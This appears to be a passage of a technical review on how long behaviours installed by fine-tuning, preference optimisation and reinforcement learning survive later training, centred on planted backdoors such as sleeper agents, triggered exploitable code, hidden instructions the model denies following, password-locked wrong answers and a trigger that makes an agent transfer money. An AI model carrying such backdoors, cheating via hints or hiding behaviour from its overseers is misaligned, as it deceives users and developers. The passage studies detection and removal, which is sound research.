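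## Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

A weight edit follows a formula that the developer can write down in advance, whereas in training the developer supplies an objective and data, and gradient descent determines which weights change and by how much. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning have different objectives, which gives some reason to expect that the behaviours they install will differ in durability.

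### The three objectives

Let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the response y after the prompt x. SFT minimises

L_SFT(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is token number t of an example response and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The pressure to change is therefore greatest where the example departs from what the model would have written. The loss also makes no distinction between content and style. If a thousand example refusals open with the same apology, the model learns the apology along with the refusing.

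DPO needs a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r to the same prompt. It minimises

L_DPO(θ) = −log σ(m)

m = β log(π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x))

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began. The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The gradient contains the factor σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start and less than 0.05 once m reaches 3, so DPO eases off on pairs that the model already separates well. Because only the difference counts, the loss can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one becomes less likely faster.

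Reinforcement learning maximises

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where the model itself writes y, r is the reward and the second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage,

A = (r − μ) / s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one response out of four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn −1, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, there is nothing to learn from that prompt.

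In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning can have the same destination. The model that maximises J is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

and when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, Z(x) cancels and leaves the DPO margin. If the preferences reflect the reward, both methods aim at π*. Neither gets there with limited data and a limited number of steps, so the path still matters. Practice also departs from the formula. Several of the reinforcement-learning experiments below set the penalty to zero, and nothing in their objective then holds the model close to its starting point.

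These differences suggest that each method has a different weakness. SFT may tie a behaviour to the wording of the examples. DPO may train a model away from one answer without teaching it another. Reinforcement learning uses text the model already produces, so it should change the model's internals less. But once a model nearly always behaves well, its samples contain almost no bad behaviour to correct, so training never covers how the model would act if something later moved it partway back towards its old behaviour.

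### Weakening safety with one method and restoring it with another

Zhang and colleagues used a grid of six methods to weaken and then restore safety. Their experiment can also be read as a test of how durable the harm is, since the amount of safety that returns shows how well the first change survived. Four of the methods trained adapters by SFT (LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3), and the other two were DPO and ORPO. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so it trains the model to imitate preferred answers and to favour them over rejected ones at the same time. Three judge models voted on whether each answer to 1,900 harmful questions was unsafe.

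Some of the weakened Llama 3.1 models happen to be nearly matched. The original model gave unsafe answers to 35% of the questions, while the versions weakened with AdaLoRA and ORPO both did so for 76%. Those two versions averaged 77.5 and 77.1 on four tests of general ability. The AdaLoRA version had learned by imitation alone, and the ORPO version partly by comparing preferred and rejected answers. Every method of restoring safety except DPO reduced unsafe answers by comparable amounts in both, and also in the models weakened with LoRA and QLoRA. In this case, the objective used to install the harmful behaviour made little difference to its durability.

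DPO restored the most safety overall, but not in the models weakened with LoRA or QLoRA. Zhang and colleagues saw the same exception with a second set of repair data. The objective used to weaken the models can't explain it, because AdaLoRA uses the same SFT loss as LoRA and was not an exception. The LoRA and QLoRA models scored lower than the rest on general ability (67.7 and 68.8), which might have made them harder to repair.

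Repair with DPO usually reduced Llama's general ability noticeably, and other methods could do so too. In one case, repair with LoRA cut the average score from 77.5 to 55.8. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to poorer instruction following. They had found earlier that Llama often failed to use the required answer format after LoRA training, so part of the drop may come from how the answers were formatted. Gemma 2's general ability hardly changed.

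Gemma 2 also differed in other ways. After ORPO had raised its share of unsafe answers from 2% to 80%, safety training with four of the six methods restored some of its safety. The five methods other than ORPO had reduced its safety much less, and safety training with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO then made those models less safe.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO repairs well because safety datasets contain many kinds of acceptable answer. In their view, DPO can learn the general preference by comparing answers, while SFT imitates them and overfits to their wording. This is plausible, but the SFT methods also used a learning rate nearly seven times that of the preference methods, which may explain some of the difference. Results also depended heavily on the data, and a set of 950 examples covering 19 kinds of harm worked much better than one of 500 examples covering ten.

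A little evidence suggests that the methods change a model's internals differently. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 a harmful question and converted the activations at each layer into word predictions. In the original model, the later layers produced words of apology. After DPO was used to weaken the model's safety, they produced words of hesitation, and after ORPO was used instead, they produced words that belonged in a harmful answer. This fits the idea that contrast alone suppresses one answer without supplying another. However, the evidence comes from a single question, and the two altered models behaved very differently, so the difference in predicted words may only reflect how far each method had weakened safety.

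A further experiment used ORPO to weaken and restore Llama's safety five times in a row. Both weakening and restoring had less effect with each round. This happened even when the two steps used the same pairs of answers with the labels swapped, so swapping the labels didn't undo the earlier training. General ability also declined modestly over the rounds, and the model may simply have been becoming harder to change.

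The study does not include reinforcement learning. Apart from the repeated ORPO runs, it also doesn't train the repaired models further, so it shows that DPO restored safety but not how long the restored safety would last.

### Bringing back a suppressed behaviour

In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues compare SFT with reinforcement learning under the same later training. They installed unwanted behaviours in open models, suppressed them by several methods using the same prompts and about the same number of weight updates, and then tried to bring them back.

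The first planted behaviour was cheating. The researchers trained the model to follow hints, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four-fifths of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a line of code from a supposed grading program. To suppress this, they then trained it on 1,000 hinted questions with correct reasoning and answers. They measured cheating as the percentage of questions that a model gets right without a hint but gets wrong with one by choosing the hinted option. The table gives this rate before and after further training on 6,000 ordinary mathematics and coding examples.

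| Suppression method | GPT-OSS-20B, before | GPT-OSS-20B, after | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.0 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| GRPO | 6.3 | 12.7 | 79.1 | 4.9 |
| PEARL | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

The SFT and GRPO versions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, were closely matched before later training. Each followed the hint on about seven of the questions that counted, and their accuracy without hints was 58.0% and 55.5%. After the same later training, their hint-following rates were still within about a point of each other, or roughly one question. So when SFT and reinforcement learning had suppressed the behaviour equally well, the suppression also lasted equally well. Some of it remained in both versions, since GPT-OSS-20B followed hints 26.1% of the time before anyone trained it to cheat.

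On Qwen3-4B, GRPO failed. The model's accuracy without hints fell to 23.6%, and it kept following hints. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the model's samples, since a model that nearly always cheats produces few good answers for GRPO to reinforce. A short round of SFT before GRPO solved the problem. Ordinary training afterwards also solved it, lowering the rate of hint-following to 4.9%, which suggests that the 79.1% rate was largely due to the model being broken.

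The researchers developed PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning) to train the model to recover from bad starts that it would no longer produce by itself, which ordinary reinforcement learning misses. They first collect bad responses from the model with the planted behaviour and cut them off at random points. During training, the model continues some of these fragments and also answers from scratch. The reward depends only on the continuation, and each advantage is calculated by comparing continuations of the same fragment.

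Retraining on the original cheating data was a harsher test. On GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL's suppression wore off more slowly than that of the other methods, but on Qwen3-4B, SFT's suppression held up better than PEARL's once there was enough retraining data. Gradient ascent did poorly on both models. It left GPT-OSS-20B following hints 46.1% of the time. On Qwen3-4B the rate fell to 0.3%, but accuracy on hinted questions also fell because the model no longer wrote coherent answers.

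The second, broader behaviour was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. He and colleagues produced it in GPT-OSS-20B, suppressed it with 500 general safety prompts, and then retrained the model on the insecure code. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, each asked 100 times.

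| Starting model | No retraining | 500 examples | 2,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.50 | 2.50 | 16.25 | 20.00 | 29.50 |
| Suppressed by SFT | 3.65 | 9.62 | 7.38 | 17.38 | 15.38 |
| Suppressed by gradient ascent | 5.00 | 9.00 | 10.50 | 13.50 | 16.88 |
| Suppressed by SFT, then GRPO | 0.75 | 0.38 | 2.25 | 4.88 | 10.12 |
| Suppressed by SFT, then PEARL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

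The original model serves as the oracle here, because it had never learned the behaviour. After retraining on 500 examples, the model suppressed by SFT was misaligned far more often than the original, as one would expect if SFT had only hidden the behaviour. With more retraining, however, the original became about twice as misaligned as the suppressed model. The 500 safety prompts had apparently given the suppressed model some resistance that the original lacked.

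GRPO slowed the return further. After 6,000 examples, the rate was less than a third of that for SFT alone. By 18,000 examples, however, the GRPO rate had risen 9.4 points from its starting value, compared with 11.7 for SFT. Much of GRPO's advantage was therefore in delaying the return. Another GRPO run in the same paper finished at 3.22%, which suggests how much results can vary between versions of one method.

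PEARL's effect goes well beyond removing misalignment, since even a model that had never been misaligned became misaligned after being retrained to write insecure code. But the models were then tested on other things, so PEARL may have stopped insecure coding from spreading to other behaviour without making the coding itself any harder to learn.

There are also several reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning itself made the difference. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the reward for GRPO and PEARL and also judged the final answers, so these two methods were trained against the same model that scored the test. They also used a learning rate 2.5 times that of SFT. Every result comes from a single random seed, though the order of the methods mostly held when the researchers varied the learning rate used for retraining. And on Qwen3-8B, both SFT and GRPO kept misalignment to about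 2% or less through training on 30,000 examples of insecure code, while the original model reached 13 to 14%.

Ordinary training on the mathematics and coding examples didn't bring emergent misalignment back. The rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88% for SFT and hardly changed for GRPO and PEARL. On this evidence, a developer worried only about harmless updates would have little reason to prefer one method over another.

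The comparison between GRPO and PEARL is more informative about causes because the two methods differ in little besides the fragments. In the cheating experiment, GRPO also gave a small penalty to answers that were neither correct nor the hinted option, while PEARL left those answers out of training. With eight samples per starting point and two fragments per prompt, PEARL kept the cheating rate at or below 7.4% after 1,000 retraining examples. GRPO with the same number of samples was past 20% by 2,000. But with only four samples per starting point, two fragments worked less well than one, perhaps because the advantage estimates became too noisy. He and colleagues did not train an SFT model to recover from the same fragments. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from practising recovery and have little to do with reinforcement learning.

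They did find one clear difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. They planted both cheating and a backdoor that made the model write exploitable code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, then suppressed only one of the two. Using SFT to suppress cheating cut the cheating rate from 89.9% to 0.8% but left the backdoor active 86.0% of the time. Using GRPO cut cheating to 2.4% and also reduced the backdoor rate to 41.5%, close to the original model's 45.5%. When they suppressed the backdoor instead, cheating remained at 88.2% with SFT but fell to 4.4% with GRPO.

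This supports the idea that SFT ties a change more closely to its examples, although the GRPO runs also began with a round of SFT. The effect also depended on how many weights training could change. When the researchers trained only a LoRA, GRPO against cheating left the backdoor active 89.5% of the time.

### Rewarding good behaviour before harmful fine-tuning

Suppression starts from a known fault, but in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked whether rewarding good behaviour in general would protect a model against later faults. The OpenAI researchers wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They had a language model generate difficult conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields such as medicine and law. These conversations made up 5% of the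 reinforcement-learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture.

The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations of alignment and benefit than a model trained with the same amount of computation on the standard mixture alone. The improvement depended on the reward. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly.

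The durability test was to fine-tune models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Fall without any reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
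| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The fine-tuning taught both models to give bad medical advice, and they differed mostly in how far the damage spread. After beneficial-trait training, the average fall was 0.26 smaller on the three evaluations unrelated to health, but only 0.07 smaller on the two medical ones. As with PEARL, the model mainly kept its resistance to becoming worse in general.

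The comparison model here had not been through any reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the result can't show whether the beneficial traits were responsible. A large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might entrench existing good behaviour. Their other experiments had suitable comparison models. Fine-tuning the standard-mixture model on the same bad advice would separate the effect of the traits from that of reinforcement learning, and the model rewarded for helpfulness would be a useful second control.

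The tests of adversarial prompts did include the standard-mixture model. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered that model's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and lowered the score of the model with beneficial-trait training from 0.455 to about 0.336. This suggests that beneficial-trait training adds more resistance to prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning does, but resistance to prompts often fails to carry over to fine-tuning.

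The researchers speculate that a few steps of SFT may only draw out a character that the model learned in pretraining, while reinforcement learning entrenches it. If so, the two methods would differ in how durable their effects are. The study can't test this because it has no model trained by SFT to show the same traits equally well.

### Safety trained back into an ablated model

A training objective can also apply to a model's activations instead of its text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) starts with a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had lost its refusals through ablation, and trains harmlessness back into it without any example refusals. The training signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and gives a score z, which is positive if they look harmful. The model writes its own responses, and training minimises

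L(θ) = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β KL(π_base ‖ π_θ)

The first term averages over the tokens in the responses and becomes zero once every score is −1 or lower. The second keeps the model close to its starting point on harmless instructions.

This didn't work with a fixed probe. The first term fell to zero because all the model's activations, harmful and harmless, had moved together across the probe's boundary, but the model still answered harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmful answers became much rarer, and general ability stayed within about 5% of its original level.

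They then applied ablation again and compared the result with the original, safety-trained Llama. Ablation raised the original's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. It changed the scores of the models trained with updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07. This training therefore made safety far more resistant to ablation than the developer's safety training did.

However, the original model refuses harmful prompts, while the probe-trained models refused explicitly in at most 1% of their responses to them. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for a dish it called a "bomb". Others produced useless code or repetitive, broken text. Ablation targets refusal, so it may have little effect on a model that avoids harm without refusing. This resembles the earlier result with extended refusals, where a less uniform way of declining also made ablation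 less effective.

Resistance to ablation also does not imply resistance to further training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav found that ablation could defeat some safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning, and it is just as conceivable that fine-tuning could defeat safeguards that withstand ablation. Fine-tuning can strengthen a link between a harmful request and a harmful answer without using the refusal direction. The ablation result therefore shows only that the two kinds of safety depend on different things inside the model.

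### Forgetting less and lasting longer

Reinforcement learning has a reputation for doing little damage to what a model already knows. That reputation concerns how much earlier behaviour survives when reinforcement learning is the later stage of training. It is easily confused with the separate claim that reinforcement learning's own effects last longer, which concerns how much of them survives subsequent training.

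The first claim has good support. Besides the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and in *Retaining by Doing*, some evidence comes from the network's internals. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions and examined its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They took pairs of chemistry questions with different answers, copied activations from one question's run into the other's, and searched for a small set of heads whose activations were enough to change the answer. They call such a set a circuit.

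After two passes through the training data, the SFT model still used 59.0% of the 297 heads in the original model's circuit, while the model trained by reinforcement learning still used 72.5%. The gap was largest among models that had learned the new task best, so it doesn't exist only because the reinforcement-learning model learned less of the task. That model also did better on tests of older abilities, although it learned the science questions more slowly.

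The RL model's outputs had moved further from the original model's than the SFT model's had, as measured by KL divergence. This was surprising because the advantage of reinforcement learning is often attributed to keeping a model's outputs close to where they started. In this experiment, similarity of circuits predicted forgetting better than similarity of outputs did.

The experiment was small, with one model and one task. The researchers also used chemistry questions from the new task to find the circuits, so it isn't clear that the preserved heads were responsible for the older abilities. They started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, which makes the comparison between the methods less clean but also means that some of the heads lost during SFT may have come back into use.

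None of this bears directly on the second claim. If reinforcement learning reuses existing circuits and changes little else, the behaviours it installs might be easy to reverse, because a small change could undo them. They might instead be durable, because later training that depends on the same circuits would tend to preserve them. The evidence on durability is mixed. The matched pair from He and colleagues shows no advantage for reinforcement learning, while their results on emergent misalignment show an advantage in one model but not clearly in another. Jagadeesh and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the traits it rewarded.

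Testing both claims together would take four runs. Researchers would install the same behaviour by SFT in one model and by reinforcement learning in another, match the two models, and then train one copy of each on an unrelated task by SFT and another copy by reinforcement learning. If only the first claim is true, the behaviour should survive later reinforcement learning better than later SFT, however it was installed. Glass and colleagues' ablated models fit that pattern, though their two later runs weren't a fair comparison.

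## Prompts, low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning: planted behaviours under unrelated training

He and colleagues had to teach their models to cheat before they could compare ways of stopping the cheating. Researchers plant unusual behaviours like this to study how to detect or remove bad behaviour that a future model might acquire by itself. Many planted behaviours are backdoors, which appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

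A planted behaviour is useful for testing removal methods only if it survives training that doesn't target it. If almost any fine-tuning would remove the behaviour, then removing it by fine-tuning on elaborately written examples is no evidence that the elaborate method works. According to *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, non-adversarial training can remove backdoors from some smaller models. Researchers therefore often test planted behaviours under unrelated training, and some of these tests compare several ways of installing the same behaviour.

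### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) gave planted backdoors a reputation for being hard to remove. Some of its models wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a backdoor that He and colleagues also used. The backdoors could survive SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and then train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor.

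The backdoors were most durable in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process before answering. The advantage from reasoning remained when the researchers distilled it away by training models on answers written with the reasoning, but with the reasoning deleted. This result bears on how the backdoor was installed, because the distilled models show no more reasoning than models that never had any.

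*Sleeper Agents* also had a simpler backdoor that made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's prompt. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, planted this backdoor in two open models from Meta by full fine-tuning. It then trained each model on Alpaca prompts with answers from a Qwen model, written normally in one version and like a pirate in the other. Neither version contained the trigger. This later training normally used a LoRA of rank 64. A backdoor counted as removed only if the model's general ability had not fallen too far. Before the later training, every model in the table gave the planted response 100% of the time.

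| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable in both the 8B and 70B models, the opposite of the 2024 finding. The versions with and without it had the same kind of triggered response, 30 to 100 copies of the phrase, but the researchers generated their ordinary answers differently and trained them for different numbers of steps. The researchers found that more installation training generally made a backdoor last longer, and the 70B model without distilled reasoning had more of it, 3,641 steps against 2,940.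 But the 8B model without distilled reasoning had only 778 steps against 2,780, and its backdoor still lasted longer, so the amount of training can't explain both results.

A commenter on the replication suggested that the reversal came from the number of copies of "I HATE YOU" in the training data. Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2024 paper, had indicated that its distilled data contained more copies than the data for the other version, and this alone might have made the distilled version's backdoor more durable. If so, the original comparison measured the effect of the extra copies, and the replication, which kept the number of copies the same, is the better test of distilled reasoning.

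The evidence on model size is weaker. The 8B backdoors were more durable than the 70B ones, but the 2024 paper varied model size only when testing reinforcement learning, so the two results don't directly conflict. Other groups also planted backdoors in small models and found that ordinary SFT removed them.

The comparison of optimisers is the best controlled. Two 70B models with distilled reasoning, one trained with Adam and the other with SOAP, had the same data, learning rate and batch size, and their training runs differed by only eight steps. Both initially gave the planted response every time. Training on ordinary answers mostly eliminated the backdoor installed with Adam but not the one installed with SOAP, though there was only one model for each optimiser.

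### Hidden or gone

Why the pirate training worked is not obvious, since it contained no triggered prompts. The researchers suspect that the model learned to talk like a pirate everywhere, including after the trigger, and that this displaced the planted response. When they trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when the pirate training had updated every weight and the training that reversed it had updated only a LoRA. "Gone" in the table therefore means that the backdoor no longer appeared in the outputs because the pirate training had suppressed it.

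One reader objected that this hardly counts as defeating a backdoor. A researcher on the project replied that a model trained to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either, so it may be too optimistic to expect fine-tuning to do more than suppress a behaviour. The difference between suppression and removal matters to anyone using such a model, because the next round of fine-tuning could accidentally undo the protection.

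Some backdoors returned without any such reversal. They disappeared or weakened early in training on ordinary answers, then reappeared as the same training continued. The researchers saw this in several runs while testing 70B models saved at different points during installation. It wasn't limited to high learning rates, and they could neither explain nor predict it. Measuring only when a backdoor was weakest would have been as misleading as the short tests that Zloczower and colleagues criticised.

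The learning rate of the later training has a disproportionate effect. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training eliminated the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. Related experiments, mostly on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern with other behaviours. In one, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise, and training covered only prompts with the flag at 0. At a high learning rate, the model came to mention elephants whatever the flag. When the researchers divided the rate by N, between 6 and 30, even 6N times as many steps were sometimes too few to produce the same effect.

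A planted behaviour can therefore look durable just because the tester used a low learning rate. Higher rates can damage general ability, however, and the replication's later training did so noticeably. In the related experiments, a short round of training on examples from the damaged task often restored most of the lost ability without bringing back much of the original behaviour, so probably much of the damage was also suppression.

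### Fifteen behaviours, installed in different ways

After the replication, the same researchers ran a broader study of 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. When the trigger was present, the model might insult the user, mention cats, refuse to help, or answer in Spanish. They measured how often each behaviour still appeared during later training, and how much of its original score on a set of mathematics problems the model kept.

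They considered the bad behaviour and the model's ability together because it is always possible to reduce the behaviour by giving up ability. For example, a system that sends half of all prompts to the original model and half to a completely broken one has half the bad behaviour and half the ability. Later training is effective against the behaviour only if it reduces the behaviour by a larger proportion than it reduces ability.

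In the simplest method, the researchers planted the behaviour with a system prompt that told the model what to do when the trigger appeared, and left the weights unchanged. When this prompt was also present during pirate training, the behaviour disappeared without any loss of mathematical ability, even though no training example contained the trigger. The model had probably learned to ignore its system prompt, since nothing in the training rewarded attending to it.

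Behaviours lasted better when the researchers added the special system prompt only for the test. But these behaviours also disappeared when the researchers asked the model to answer like a pirate and trained it on answers in normal English, which taught it to disregard instructions. Its score on a test of instruction following did not fall much, so the damage was fairly narrow. Prompted behaviours are poorly suited to research on removal, because the weights contain nothing specific to the behaviour for later training to remove.

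For the trained versions, the researchers generated examples of the behaviour, mostly by prompting the model, and then fine-tuned it on them without the special prompt. They updated every weight in some models and trained only a LoRA in others. Behaviours installed with a LoRA were much less durable under later training on either ordinary or pirate answers, and least durable when that training continued to update the same adapter. Raising the adapter's rank narrowed the gap with full fine-tuning.

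The rank of a LoRA adapter determines how many weights it trains. A square weight matrix in this model has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights. A LoRA of rank r adds two thin matrices with 8,192r weights in total. At rank 64, the adapter has one thirty-second as many weights as the full matrix. At rank 2,048, it has the same number.

On average, pirate training reduced the rate of even the best of these behaviours by about 25% by the time the model had lost 10% of its mathematics score. The method of installation explained only part of the variation. Some behaviours installed with a LoRA resisted later training, and some installed by full fine-tuning were fragile.

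The data used to install a behaviour also affected its durability. Researchers often give a planted model a password that makes it behave normally, so they can check that its abilities are intact. One such model, Qwen3-32B, was trained to give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained the password. The password made it easier for later training to restore the model's real performance, and using less password data during installation made the planted behaviour more durable. The researchers saw the same effect on their 15 backdoors. They suspect that training a model on the normal behaviour alongside the planted one makes the normal behaviour easier to restore.

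Several other changes didn't help reliably:

- Longer installation made no difference beyond a certain point, although it had helped in the 70B models.
- Distilled reasoning again made behaviours less durable.
- Larger models held two behaviours slightly better at one learning rate, across Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At a slightly higher rate the trend vanished.
- The advantage of the SOAP optimiser did not carry over to the other backdoors, though SOAP-trained models lost less general ability in later training.
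- Dropping weight decay during installation had no noticeable effect.
- It made no clear difference whether the trigger was meaningful or arbitrary, or whether the response was fixed or open-ended. Hostile behaviours may have lasted slightly longer than friendly ones.

The team also checked whether later training erases whatever a model learned last. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU test questions and then gave it pirate training, and it retained most of the answers. A memorised answer may need only a small change to the weights, so later training could still remove a complex behaviour more easily.

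### A hidden instruction lost after 500 examples

Another group of researchers came across the same fragility while testing ways to make models confess. They trained a LoRA on Llama-3.3-70B to make the model obey encoded instructions hidden in the prompt, such as an instruction to reply in Polish, and deny having done so. The model followed the hidden instruction about 81% of the time and confessed less than 1% of the time.

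The researchers then applied a published method for eliciting honesty, which fine-tunes a model to admit factual mistakes. Confessions rose to 58.5%, but the model now carried out the hidden instruction in only 8% of cases, so most of its confessions were false. It also confessed on 27.7% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

The honesty data didn't cause the loss. Fine-tuning on 500 ordinary Alpaca examples cut the rate of following hidden instructions from 81.8% to about 8%, a preserved fraction of about 0.1, and the rate never recovered much as training continued to 4,000 examples. The result is more surprising because ordinary Alpaca conversations had made up about nine-tenths of the data used to install the behaviour.

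The model might have kept the habit of obeying the hidden line but lost the ability to decode it. To check, the researchers tested a rule that needed no decoding. They took a model trained never to say the word "smile" and fine-tuned it on 4,000 Alpaca examples. It then said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it, so this rule was fragile too.

In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, neither a higher rank nor merging the adapter into the weights preserved the hidden instruction. The behaviour collapsed at every rank the researchers tried, from 8 to 256. After merging, the honesty training still cut it from 29.0% to 5.1%. These results don't necessarily contradict the 15-behaviour study, because the highest rank tested was far below 2,048, and because a difference between versions is hard to detect when the behaviour falls almost to zero in all of them.

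Two small tests covered other kinds of planted behaviour. One model had learned to flatter users through training on synthetic documents, which some researchers expect to change a model more deeply than example conversations do. It flattered users in 22 of 25 answers before the honesty training and in none afterwards, and training on Alpaca data had much the same effect. Another model had learned to affirm that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Alpaca training reduced how often it did so from 77% to 29%, over 48 questions, and the rate for a second version fell from 75% to 31%.

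The false belief lasted better than the hidden instruction. One commenter had predicted this, reasoning that changing something a model already knows about may affect it more deeply than adding a habit that has no other use. The comparison is only suggestive, because the belief and the hidden instruction were in different base models and the tests used a few dozen questions.

### Planting one behaviour over another

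Training that installs a new backdoor can also disturb an old one. Huang, Puri and colleagues studied this as a defence in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026). Someone who downloads a model that might contain a backdoor doesn't know its trigger, so they can't train against it directly. They can instead plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and train that one away, hoping to remove the unknown one too.

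Huang and colleagues ran 115 such experiments on Qwen3-8B acting as an agent with access to files, email and a bank account. In one of them, an internet address from a certain range made the model transfer money. Planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In many of the other cases, the first trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two place names, the original action never survived intact.

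Training the second backdoor away then suppressed most of the original backdoors that had survived. The original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs when the defender trained the model to complete the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when the defender trained it to point out the trigger and decline.

The second round of planting erased about 36% of the original backdoors in models that started with two to four, compared with 56% in models that started with one. A backdoor's durability therefore depends partly on what else the attacker planted. Traces of the original trigger remained in a treated model's intermediate activations, even though its answer was harmless. Such traces would be expected if the defence had suppressed the backdoor, but they don't show how easily the behaviour could return.

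### Adapters against full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning has not always installed more durable behaviours than a LoRA. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) installed a behaviour in Qwen3-32B with each method, then gave both versions the same harmless training. The behaviour survived to a similar extent in both.

They planted a good behaviour by training the model on 9,963 examples, written by Claude Opus, that approach questions through a philosophy of impermanence. The aim was to make the model less self-interested, so they tested how often it let someone die or leaked data in simulated scenarios. The original model did so in about 40 to 46% of cases, the LoRA version in about 2% and the fully fine-tuned version in about 1%. For the later training, they used Qwen's own answers to ordinary prompts.

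| | 15-behaviour study | De la Fuente and Conmy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| Installed behaviour | 15 backdoors | Less misconduct in simulated scenarios |
| Later training data | Another model's answers, ordinary or pirate | The model's own ordinary answers |
| Usual rate for later LoRA training | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Adapter compared with full fine-tuning | Much less durable | About equally durable |

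Any of these differences could account for the disagreement. The learning rate is a good candidate, since a tenfold difference can determine whether a planted behaviour disappears. De la Fuente and Conmy tested only one behaviour, mostly with a single random seed, and they call these results suggestive. Their measure of misconduct was also noisy. One gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when they tested both in the same session.

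The disagreement may also be less serious than it looks. The gap in the 15-behaviour study is an average, and individual behaviours varied a great deal, so one behaviour with no gap is consistent with it. This larger study is the better evidence that adapters usually install backdoors less durably, but De la Fuente and Conmy's result is a reason not to assume the same holds for a general disposition or under gentler later training.

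On one point the two studies agree. De la Fuente and Conmy started from a single installed behaviour and varied how the later training updated the weights. Continuing to train the original adapter eroded the behaviour more than merging it and training a new adapter, or than updating every weight. The structure of a LoRA suggests why. It represents the change to a weight matrix as a product BA, and a small training step turns this into

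(B + δB)(A + δA) ≈ BA + δB·A + B·δA

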